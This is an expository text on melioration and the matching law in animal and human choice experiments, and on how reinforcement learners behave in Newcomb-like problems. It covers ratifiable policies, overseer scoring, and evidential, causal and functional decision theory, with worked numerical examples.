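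Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed in 1980 that animals reach this balance by melioration, shifting towards whichever option currently has the higher average reward. The shift stops when the averages are equal. Melioration is average-reward learning that uses recent averages, and it ignores how a choice affects later rewards.

This can substantially reduce the learner's total reward. Suppose one key gives food on 20% of pecks, regardless of the pigeon's earlier pecks. At a second key, food has a 10% chance of arriving each round and stays until the pigeon pecks that key. If the pigeon pecks the second key at random in a share p of rounds, a fraction 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p) of those pecks give food. Four ways of behaving give the following results.

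| Behaviour | Share of pecks on second key | Rewards per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Never peck the second key | 0% | 20.0 |
| Meliorate until the averages are equal | 44% | 20.0 |
| Best random mix | 14% | 23.4 |
| Peck the second key every eighth round | 12.5% | 24.6 |

The meliorating pigeon earns no more than if the second key did not exist, because it visits that key so often that food has rarely become available since its last visit. Herrnstein and colleagues report that in typical experiments of this kind, rats and pigeons lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards by approximately meliorating. They also describe a 1983 experiment with a different schedule, in which pigeons ended up between melioration and the best policy.

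### One payoff rule, two rankings

Researchers study human participants with a task called the Harvard game, in which choosing the option that pays more now lowers later payoffs from both options. If f is the share of option A in the learner's last ten choices, option A pays 8 − 6f and option B pays 6 − 6f.

If a learner flips a fair coin before each choice, f averages one half before either option, so its average payoffs are 5 for A and 3 for B. If a learner stays with one option for a long time before switching, f is near 1 when it chooses A and near 0 when it chooses B, so its average payoffs are near 2 for A and 6 for B. A has the higher average for the first learner and B for the second, even though the payoff rule is the same.

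| How the learner chooses | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip every round | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Alternating runs of 10 | 5.30 | 2.70 |
| Alternating runs of 17 | 3.94 | 4.06 |
| Alternating runs of 100 | 2.33 | 5.67 |

The coin-flip averages correctly measure the immediate effect of one choice. Replacing a single B with an A adds 2 points in that round, whatever f is. The averages from long runs are badly confounded as estimates of this effect, because choosing A goes with a history that lowers its payoff. But they approximate the effect of a policy. A learner that always chooses A earns 2 points per round, and one that always chooses B earns 6.

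The two effects differ because choosing A also raises f by 0.1 for the next ten rounds, which lowers the payoff in each of those rounds by 0.6. Choosing A once therefore changes the total payoff by 2 − 6 = −4 points, the same as the difference per round between the two policies. The two figures match exactly here because the later loss doesn't depend on what the learner chooses in those rounds.

Generating actions independently is therefore not enough. It makes each average equal to the interventional reward for that round, but choosing A also reduces rewards in later rounds. When a coin decides the actions in those rounds, A and B are chosen equally often, so the reduction lowers both averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The same thing happens whenever the learner chooses A with a fixed probability. A learner that chooses A at random 90% of the time averages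 2.6 for A and 0.6 for B, and one that chooses it 10% of the time averages 7.4 and 5.4. A's average is 2 points higher in every case, so a learner that follows these averages ends up always choosing A and earns 2 points per round, instead of the 6 it would earn by always choosing B.

To measure the effect of a policy, the learner can randomise whole blocks of rounds. For example, it could flip a coin to decide which option to use for the next 100 rounds and leave the first ten rounds of each block out of the averages. The averages would then be exactly 2 and 6. If the learner starts a long run for some other reason, that reason may confound the results. The learner also has to know roughly how long the effects of a choice last. The same is true when its choices affect what another learner learns.

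Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009), in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*, treat the learner as a series of selves, one for each moment. If each self cares only about its own reward and cannot see the state of the world, the game between them has an equilibrium that satisfies the matching law. This equilibrium can be like mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, each self gains 2 points by choosing A but reduces the reward of each of the next ten selves by 0.6. Always choosing B also satisfies the matching law, because B then accounts for all the choices and all the rewards. But it is not an equilibrium, because any single self would gain by switching to A. Loewenstein and colleagues do not mean the selves literally. People and animals remember past choices and care about future rewards, but they may not understand how the two are connected.

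### Experiments on melioration in people

In an experiment that Herrnstein and his co-authors published in 1986, 17 people earned two cents for each press of one of two keys. The wait after a press was always two seconds shorter for the first key, but the waits for both keys grew with the number of first-key presses among the last ten. After 100 practice choices, participants had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. Always pressing the first key earned 67% as much as always pressing the second. Nobody pressed only the second key, and 16 of the 17 pressed the first key more often than the second. More than 40% pressed the first key at least nine times in ten.

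Participants might have been too impatient to wait for the second key, or they might not have noticed how their choices affected later waits. In their 1993 experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a simulated money machine that dropped coins. In one experiment, 64 people made 400 paid choices, and the coins' value depended on either the last 6 choices or the last 20. They scored participants from 0 for melioration to 1 for earning as much as possible. The average score was 0.81 with the shorter history and 0.67 with the longer one, where the effect of past choices was harder to detect.

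The kind of reward made a larger difference. When the choice changed how long each coin took to fall, participants chose the immediately better option almost 80% of the time. When the choice changed the coin's value, which the screen showed in cents after each choice, they did so about 30% of the time. People can probably compare numbers more easily than waits.

A further experiment tested whether impatience explained the behaviour. In one condition, each falling coin cost the participant a cent, so participants wanted the coins to fall slowly. Choosing the slower coin helped at once but made later coins fall faster. Someone who was merely impatient for coins to fall would have chosen the faster coin and done well. With a history of ten choices, participants still chose the slower coin about 74% of the time, compared with 85% for the faster coin when they were earning money. The difference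 between earning and losing narrowly missed significance (p = .07), so this kind of impatience explains little of the behaviour. A preference for early payment also seems an unlikely cause, since participants received their money at the end of the session. Lack of information was not the whole cause either, because explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly corrected the behaviour in other experiments in the series.

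*A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) found a similar division in four experiments. Participants chose the option with the higher long-run payoff when the size of the payoff varied, but meliorated when its probability varied. Practice without rewards overcame the tendency to meliorate.

Brown and Lovett (2001), in *The Effects of Reducing Information on a Modified Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, used a game in which the available payoffs depend only on the player's previous choice. The player chooses between 3 and 4 units of points in the top row of a board, and between 1 and 2 in the bottom row. Taking the larger amount sends the player to the bottom row for the next choice, and taking the smaller amount sends them to the top. Compared with taking the smaller amount, taking the larger earns 1 more now but makes both options worth 2 less on the next turn.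 If a player chose at random, the larger option would average 3 and the smaller 2, but always taking the larger amount earns 2 per turn, while always taking the smaller earns 3.

Fifty students who could see the whole board took the smaller amount 86.5% of the time. Another 30, who could not see where each choice would send them, did so 81% of the time. Brown and Lovett then replaced the certain amounts with chances of winning 5 points that had the same expected values. In that condition, 20 students took the option with the lower expected value 53.5% of the time, not significantly different from chance. Apparently they neither meliorated nor found the best policy. The students in the first two experiments were unusually good at mathematics. They switched suddenly to a fixed strategy, and on the next choice those thinking aloud stopped to add up the points from different sequences, which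 is much harder to do when each reward is uncertain.

More feedback does not necessarily help. Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, used a version of Tunney and Shanks's task and expected frequent feedback about expected and optimal gains to reduce melioration, but performance stayed below the optimum. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as rational choice*, again found that most participants failed to adopt the best strategy, but questioned whether this was irrational, given how hard the task is to learn. The worked example supports their doubt. A learner that alternated between the options would have to stay with each for 17 rounds at a time before B had the higher average, and its early rewards would give it no reason to do so.

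### When matching also maximises reward

Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, identify what melioration leaves out. Suppose that a learner chooses A at random with probability p, and that its average rewards at that mix are A(p) and B(p). Its mean reward is pA(p) + (1 − p)B(p). If p rises slightly, the mean reward changes at the rate

[A(p) − B(p)] + [p × A′(p) + (1 − p) × B′(p)],

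where A′ and B′ are the rates at which the averages change with p. The first bracket is the gain from choosing A more often at current payoffs, and the second is the effect on the payoffs themselves. In the worked example, the first bracket is 2 and the second is −6.

The whole expression is zero at the best mix of two options, but only the first bracket is zero at a matching mix. Sakai and Fukai prove that any method of seeking the highest reward leads to matching if it ignores the second bracket.

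If payoffs do not depend on past choices, as in a standard bandit, the second bracket is zero and ignoring it does no harm. A learner that meliorates will choose the better arm every time, which satisfies the matching law. Sakai and Fukai distinguish this from "probability matching", in which someone chooses an arm that gives a reward 60% of the time twice as often as one that gives a reward 30% of the time. Probability matching breaks the matching law because the two arms' average rewards remain unequal.

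Matching can also give the best random mix when payoffs depend on past choices. If food arrives and waits at both keys, the extra food from using a key slightly more often is the square of that key's average reward. Equal averages then mean equal extra food, so the pigeon cannot gain by shifting its mix. In the earlier example, food waited only at the second key. The extra food from using the first key more often equaled its average reward, rather than the square, so equal averages did not give the best mix.

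Even the best random mix may be far from the best policy. In one of Sakai and Fukai's examples, the first option never pays after itself and always pays after the second option. The second option pays 20% of the time after the first and 40% of the time after itself. Matching earns 0.25 per choice and the best random mix earns 0.45. Alternating earns 0.6, but it requires the learner to base each choice on its previous one.

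Sakai and Fukai call the information a learner uses in this way its state variables. They show that the matching strategy finds the best policy if the state variables include everything in the history that affects later rewards, unless the learner gets stuck at a local optimum. If the state variables leave out some of that information, the matching strategy may earn less than the best policy that uses the same variables.

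Sorting rewards by state removed the reversal in the earlier prisoner's dilemmas, but it would not be enough in the A/B example, where A gives 2 more points than B in every state. The learner also has to credit each choice with the value of the state it leads to. The state is the exact sequence of the last ten choices, and order matters because the oldest choice drops out next. The number of possible sequences doubles with each choice added to the history, from 64 for 6 choices to 1,024 for 10 and over a million for 20, though people probably do not keep track of these sequences.

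### Learning from covariance

Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, propose that the matching law results from how connections between nerve cells change. In their theory, a connection strengthens if unusually high activity tends to go with high reward, and weakens if it tends to go with low reward. They prove that learning driven by this covariance generally leads to matching.

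A simpler rule from Seung (2004), in *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum*, shows why. Let a be 1 if the learner chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, and let p be the probability of A. After each reward, the learner changes the logarithm of the odds of choosing A by

learning rate × reward × (a − p).

A reward after A raises the odds, and a reward after B lowers them. The average change is proportional to the covariance between the reward and the choice, which equals

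p(1 − p) × (average reward for A − average reward for B).

Learning therefore stops when the averages are equal or the learner uses only one option. The covariance here includes the real immediate effect of choosing A, unlike the covariance in the formula for confounding, which concerns the rewards that one action would bring on different occasions.

The rule ignores delayed effects because it credits each reward only to the latest choice. Loewenstein and Seung show that adding the covariances between the reward and all past activity leads to maximisation instead. In the A/B example, with random choices, A raises the current reward by 2, and each A among the last ten choices lowers it by 0.6. A learner that credits each reward to the current choice and the three before it still favours A, because 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If it includes a fourth past choice, the sum falls to −0.4, so it starts to prefer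 B, the better policy, without needing to remember all ten choices.

A longer memory also makes learning noisier, because the learner credits each reward to many choices that had nothing to do with it. Seung suggests that a short memory may therefore be worthwhile if it lets an animal learn faster or adapt to a changing environment. *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* reports that matching earns nearly as much reward as the best policy in many practical situations.

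Some learners that use average rewards do not match. Sakai and Fukai found that Q-learning without state variables fails to match because it sets its choice probabilities directly from its estimates of the two rewards. In their version, it would choose each option half the time when its estimates are equal, even if the rewards are equal only at some other mix of choices.

Real nerve cells are unlikely to calculate a covariance exactly. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, simulated connections that subtract only 90% of the average activity from the current activity. This error greatly changed the connections' strengths, but the analysis predicts only a small effect on choices. The model divides its choices slightly more evenly than its rewards, a pattern called undermatching that animals often show. However, the error makes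 behaviour more sensitive to other flaws in the network.

Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, found matching with slight undermatching in fruit flies. Eighteen flies chose between two odours in three blocks of 80 trials each, and the researchers rewarded them by activating their sugar-sensing nerve cells with light. A win-stay, lose-shift rule did not explain the flies' choices well, and they needed 15 to 20 trials to adjust when the reward probabilities changed. The researchers attribute the behaviour to a learning rule that compares rewards with expectations, in the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain.

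Rewards for both odours became available at random and stayed available until collected, as at the pigeons' keys, so matching was close to the best random mix. The experiment supports a covariance-like learning rule, but it could not show whether flies would keep matching even when it earned them far less than another strategy. A schedule like the A/B example would test that, because always choosing the immediately better odour would earn less than always choosing the other.

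## Newcomb's problem and learners that are predicted

In Newcomb's problem, rewards depend on what someone else predicted a person would choose, rather than on the person's earlier choices, as in the experiments on melioration. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in 1969.

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the person chooses, a reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box if it expected the person to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise.

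| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Two-boxing brings $1,000 more than one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty. But if the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice the person makes, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, as Huttegger (2023) calculates in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

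These payoffs have the same form as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher average payoff if one-boxers find the box full more than 0.1 percentage points more often than two-boxers do, as they would with a predictor that was right 50.1% of the time.

In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem. Each player's move is good evidence of the other's but has no effect on it. If a near-copy matches a player's move 90% of the time and the payoffs are 7, 5, 3 and 0, the player averages 4.5 when it cooperates and 3.4 when it defects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" if an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effects.

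Philosophers have two main theories of what to do in such cases. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward given that one takes it, E[R | A=a], computed from the chooser's beliefs rather than from a record. Causal decision theory recommends the action that would bring about the highest expected reward, E[R | do(a)]. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the difference to the states of the world that a decision-maker lists before comparing actions. Evidential theory requires these states to be probabilistically independent of the actions, and causal theory requires them to be causally independent. Whether the box is full is causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, so evidential theory recommends one-boxing and causal theory recommends two-boxing.

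### What the predictor tracks

For a learner that faces the problem many times, the prediction is a hidden variable. The learner's averages depend on what the predictor knows.

If the predictor foresees the action itself and is right 90% of the time, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing averages $101,000, so an average-reward learner will one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard reinforcement learners learned the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

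Suppose instead that the predictor knows only the learner's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action. The learner one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor independently fills the box with probability p. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever action the learner takes. For every fixed p, one-boxing averages p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing averages $1,000 more.

If the policy alternates between long periods of 90% and 10% one-boxing and the learner pools its experience across them, one-boxing again looks far better. The same happened with cooperation when two learners' cooperation rates drifted together.

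| What the predictor tracks | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The action, with 90% accuracy | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| A fixed policy of 90% one-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| A fixed policy of 10% one-boxing | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| A policy that alternates between the two | $820,000 | $181,000 |

In every row, switching from one-boxing to two-boxing after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty would gain $1,000. The averages under a fixed policy measure this effect correctly. But a learner that follows them will two-box more and more often, and the predictor will fill the box less and less often. A policy that one-boxes with probability p has a mean reward of $1,000 + p × $999,000, so the learner ends up with $1,000 per round when it could have had $1,000,000. As in the Harvard game, the effect of one choice and the effect of a policy have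 opposite signs.

In practice, the learner would have trouble detecting the $1,000 difference. With p at one half, the contents of the opaque box have a standard deviation of $500,000. The learner would have to try each action about half a million times before the standard error of the difference between its averages fell to $1,000. Even a slight drift in the policy over that time could outweigh the true difference.

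A learner can let a private coin decide its action in some rounds and average the rewards from those rounds separately. If the predictor can't foresee the coin, two-boxing will average $1,000 more than one-boxing in those rounds. If the predictor foresees the coin with 90% accuracy, the averages will be the same as in the other rounds, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The learner then can't generate its action independently of the prediction, so a randomised experiment would not reveal that two-boxing adds $1,000.

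### Environments that respond to a policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners whose policy is visible to their surroundings. They give the example of a driverless car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, without other drivers knowing which. The careful days will have fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys, which could make careful driving look like the better choice. But if a company sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys will then take much longer than on the careful days, and careful driving will lose some of its safety benefit.

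Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which these probabilities can also depend directly on the policy. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, so it need not behave like a rational player in a game.

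Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent these versions because the reward depends only on the action. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows the policy is more realistic for AI, since a program can draw its actions pseudo-randomly while the predictor learns the probabilities from its source code.

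### Ratifiable policies

A value-based learner estimates how much reward follows each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it gives positive probability only to actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, in the long run, the learner must almost always take an action whose estimated average reward is highest or close to it. Second, if the learner's policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true average rewards under the limiting policy. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two related methods meet the second assumption if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

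The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to a limit that sometimes takes an action with a lower true average than another. The estimates converge to the true averages, so from some point on the learner ranks the worse action lower. The probability that it takes that action then shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

In Newcomb's problem with a policy predictor, two-boxing has the higher average reward under every policy, so the only ratifiable policy is always two-boxing. The best policy, always one-boxing, is not ratifiable, and the learner can't converge to it.

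A learner that stops exploring has more freedom. Bell and colleagues show that all the actions it still takes in the limit must have equal averages, but an action it has stopped taking could be better. A learner could therefore settle on one-boxing if it gave up two-boxing early enough. Even this weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In one of their examples, with p the probability of the first action, the two actions have average rewards of

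first action: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²

second action: −100(p − 1/2)².

The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5 per round. But the first action always averages 1 more than the second, so if a learner that keeps exploring converges, it converges to taking the first action every time, which earns −24.

A ratifiable policy does not always earn less than the best policy. In Death in Damascus, a person must choose whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the person will be. If Death knows only the policy, and escaping him is worth 10 and meeting him 0, the best policy is to flip a coin, which earns 5 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy. If the person were more likely to stay, fleeing would have the higher average reward, and if they were more likely to flee, staying would. Philosophers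 disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, and Bell and colleagues do not try to settle this.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues also show that a learner may not converge to any policy. A learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate, apart from random exploration that fades over time, can't converge in Death in Damascus because it never chooses both cities equally often. In a more complex problem with three actions, they prove that a broad class of learners almost surely fails to converge, even though a ratifiable policy exists, because learning moves them away from that policy whenever they get close to it.

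Some learners do reach a mixed policy. Bell and colleagues changed Death in Damascus so that meeting Death in Aleppo was worth 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They simulated "softmax" learners, which favour actions with higher estimates but spread their choices more widely when a temperature setting is high. The learners reliably converged to the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. If it falls too fast, a learner can presumably keep choosing Aleppo, for an average of 5, because it hardly ever tries Damascus.

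Another experiment used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the learner. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The learners kept switching between moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these kinds of learners never converge in this game.

A learner may do better if it fails to converge. The only ratifiable policy in this game is to choose the three moves equally often, which earns an average of −3. A learner that chooses its current favourite move 99% of the time nearly always draws, whichever move that is, and earns an average of about −0.09.

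In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box can contain 10 and the transparent box contains 5. A learner averages all its past rewards for each action, then takes the action with the higher average in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%. The predictor knows these probabilities and which action currently has the higher average. When one-boxing has the higher average, new rewards average 9.5 for one-boxing and 14.5 for two-boxing. When two-boxing has the higher average, they average 0.5 for one-boxing and 5.5 for two-boxing. The learner switches back and forth for the same reason as the coupled Q-learners, because it updates the average for its preferred action more often.

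If chance variation averages out, the learner prefers one-boxing about 94% of the time and earns about 9.5 per round, compared with 5.25 for a learner that always preferred two-boxing. This does not contradict the theorem, because the learner's policy never converges. As with the Q-learners, the result depends on the starting point. If one-boxing has had the higher average in less than about 6% of past rounds, the learner stays with two-boxing.

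### Learning which policy works

Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that a learner that applies the law of effect to a series of Newcomb-like problems follows evidential decision theory. The average reward from past occasions when the learner took action a estimates E[R | A=a], the quantity that evidential decision theory maximises.

This seems to conflict with Bell and colleagues' theorem, in which learning leads to two-boxing. They explain that most earlier work, including Oesterheld's note, has the learner assign values directly to policies, or to whatever the learner chooses. In their model, the learner chooses a policy but assigns values to actions. With a policy predictor, a learner that tried "always one-box" and "always two-box" for long periods and averaged the rewards from each would record $1,000,000 for the first and $1,000 for the second.

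*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers a set of hypotheses about its environment and picks the policy with the best worst case across them. The paper tests the agent on a Newcomb problem in which a full opaque box holds 10 and the transparent box holds 1. If the predictor's accuracy is α, switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the chance that the opaque box is full by 2α − 1 and gives up a certain 1. One-boxing is therefore better if 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55, and the agent one-boxed above that accuracy.

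The test provides little evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. It also provides little evidence about worst cases, because the agent had only one hypothesis to consider, which made the worst case the same as the expected reward. The agent one-boxed because it evaluated whole policies and accounted for how the prediction depended on them.

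### Who decides how to score the choice

How an agent receives its reward can also determine which decision theory it follows. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. Each may reason evidentially or causally, and Oesterheld works out whose reasoning determines the agent's behaviour.

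If the overseer sees how much money the agent made and uses that amount as the score, an evidential agent will one-box and a causal agent will two-box, whatever decision theory the overseer holds.

If the overseer sees only the agent's choice and has to estimate the money, which action scores higher depends on the overseer's decision theory. With a 90% accurate predictor, an evidential overseer would score one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A causal overseer who thought the box was full half the time would score them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's choice directly causes the score, so causal and evidential agents both choose whichever action the overseer scores higher.

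Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, and leaves open which decision theory describes existing learning algorithms. But the same scores would also lead an average-reward learner under a causal overseer to learn to two-box, because its rewards would already be estimates of the interventional rewards. An overseer who wants to control the learner this way has to give the score before seeing the money. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning.

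### Whether the averages mislead

A causal decision theorist would say that $900,000 and $101,000 are misleading in the same way as the raw success rates for kidney-stone treatments, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty and the choice can't change that. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for when evidential reasoning misleads an agent. The agent holds fixed a factor that affects the outcome and correlates with its action but is not caused by that action. In Newcomb's problem, an obvious factor to hold fixed is the contents of the box. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whether the box is full or empty, so by this test the averages are misleading.

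Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". On this view, someone who one-boxes gives up $1,000 to receive good news about a box whose contents are already fixed. If one-boxers end up richer, it is because the predictor rewards people disposed to one-box. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have left with nothing by taking only that box.

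Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* summarises the opposing argument that one-boxers tend to walk away rich and two-boxers poor, and that it is better to be rich. Anyone who one-boxes joins the group that averages $900,000. An evidentialist can add that the kidney-stone case is different because a patient can ask how large the stone is. The relevant record is then that of patients with similar stones, which favours surgery. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser can't see inside the box and may have no other information that would make the overall record less relevant.

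Both sides accept the averages as forecasts. Oesterheld points out that even a causal decision theorist who has just asked for both boxes should expect only about $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether a forecast that depends on one's own choice is a reason to make that choice. Causal decision theorists think a learner should compare actions by their effects, and the averages mislead a learner only if it takes them to measure those effects.

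A third view is that we should judge policies rather than single actions. It differs from the evidential view in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the person to one-box after seeing it there. For someone who sees the million, one-boxing gives no further evidence about what the box contains, so evidential and causal theory both recommend taking the extra $1,000. But a predictor that foresees this will leave the box empty, so a person whose policy is to one-box on seeing the million does much better. A learner that grouped its rewards by what it saw in the box would find that two-boxing earned $1,000 more in both groups, so it would learn to two-box and would find the box empty almost every time.

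*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory distinct from both evidential and causal decision theory. It treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that the predictor may also have modelled, and recommends the output that gives the best results across everything that depends on it, including any prediction based on the same procedure. On this view, the averages mislead in a different case, when they come from a fixed policy and favour two-boxing by $1,000, because they leave out how the prediction would change if the procedure gave a different answer.

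A causal decision theorist can reply that their theory recommends one-boxing as a policy to anyone who can bind themselves to it before the prediction, in a way the predictor would notice, because doing so would gain them $999,000. If someone can't bind themselves, that is arguably a limitation of the person and not a fault in the theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne made a similar argument, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

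### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists deny that their theory recommends one-boxing. According to the tickle defence, which Huttegger traces to the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, an agent that knows its own inclinations well enough learns nothing more from its action. Suppose a person felt a tickle in one finger whenever the predictor had filled the box. After checking for the tickle, the person would know what was in the box, so choosing one box would provide no further evidence.

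Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something equivalent, because whatever the predictor detected must influence the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can observe. Suppose half of all people feel drawn to one-boxing and half to two-boxing, the predictor detects this perfectly, and 90% of people follow their inclination. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, exactly as they would if the predictor foresaw 90% of actions. But people who feel drawn to one-boxing get $1,000,000 if they one-box and $1,001,000 if they two-box, while people who feel drawn to two-boxing get nothing if they one-box and $1,000 if they two-box. An agent that notices its inclination and treats it as information, as the regret decision criterion requires, will therefore two-box either way.

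The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation might stop before it leads to the two-boxing that the tickle defence predicts. In his model, an agent gradually becomes surer that it will take the action that currently has the higher evidential value. As it does, its action provides less evidence about the box. Let x be the agent's probability of two-boxing, and suppose that one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 3.2x(1 − x), which is 80 percentage points at x = 1/2. The two actions have equal value when this increase is 0.1 percentage points. An agent that starts undecided moves towards one-boxing and stops when it is about 99.97% sure that it will one-box.

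Huttegger replies that the agent has no good reason to stop there, because its action is still correlated with the contents of the box and further thought could reveal something relevant. In his model, the agent keeps examining its own attitudes even when the two actions look equally good, and the correlation keeps shrinking. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but it always ends up two-boxing.

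This conclusion depends on the agent being able to discover everything the predictor knew. Huttegger accepts that a predictor might know more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does. He describes an agent in this position as lacking integrity, because it believes that something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule affects its choice. Lewis objected that people who don't fully know themselves still need advice about what to do. Huttegger answers that we should compare decision theories in their best versions.

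The defence also has an unwelcome consequence for the learner whose policy alternates between 90% and 10% one-boxing. If it sorted its rewards by the policy it was following, it would find that two-boxing earned $1,000 more on average in both periods. It would know its inclination and have the right estimate for a single choice. But if it then switched to two-boxing permanently, its mean reward would fall from about $500,500 to $1,000 per round.

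### Correlations that survive a change of behaviour

Suppose a learner sees from its record that one-boxing has averaged $900,000 and decides to one-box from now on. Whether the box will still be full depends on what the prediction is based on.

| Basis of the prediction | If a private coin decides one choice | If the learner changes its policy for good |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight of the action, including any coin flip | The prediction still matches | The prediction still matches |
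| The learner's current policy | The prediction ignores the coin | The prediction changes with the policy |
| The learner's past choices | Only later predictions can change | The prediction changes after a delay |
| A trait fixed long ago | The prediction stays the same | The prediction stays the same |

If the predictor relies on a fixed trait, the correlation between people's choices and the box's contents disappears once everyone chooses based on the average payoffs. Suppose the predictor used a personality test that people took years ago, and half of them got a result that led it to fill the box. If everyone now saw the averages and decided to one-box, half the boxes would still be empty. One-boxers would average $500,000, and anyone who took both boxes would average $501,000.

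A similar argument appears in *chocolate ice cream after all*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of a puzzle in which people drink one of two sodas at random. One soda comes with a $1,000,000 prize and makes people more likely to choose chocolate ice cream. If everyone who follows a certain decision rule chooses chocolate, half of them will still have had the other soda. Among people who follow the rule, choosing chocolate is not correlated with winning the prize, even if it is in the general population. A record of people who chose on impulse may therefore be a poor guide for people who choose by a rule.

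If the predictor relies on past choices, one-boxing affects what the box contains later. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if the learner one-boxed in the previous round. Two-boxing then gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round. As in the Harvard game, a learner that chose by coin flip and averaged only immediate rewards would miss the delayed loss and estimate that two-boxing earns $1,000 more.

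The correlation between two copies' choices holds when a change comes from the reasoning they share, but not when it reaches only one of them. *Can you control the past?* imagines a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that receive exactly the same inputs. If one program's reasoning leads it to defect, the other's will too, and each will get 3 points instead of the 5 they would get by both cooperating. The essay concludes that, in a sense, you can "control" events you have no causal interaction with. If an engineer instead edits only one of two cooperating copies to defect, the edited copy gets 7.

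Oesterheld notes that two copies' decisions remain dependent even if both know their common source code. The code determines the output, but an agent may not know that output until it has finished deciding, so its decision can still give it evidence about the copy's. This is a problem for the tickle defence, because the agent can know all the facts that caused both decisions and still learn something from its own.

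When one of two near-copies changes its behavior, their actions stay correlated to the extent that both go through the steps that produce the change. Two programs with the same code but different experiences might have matched in 90% of past rounds because they started with the same habits. If one then reads an analysis of the game and switches to defection, that rate is a poor guide to what the other will do, though they may well switch together if both read the analysis.

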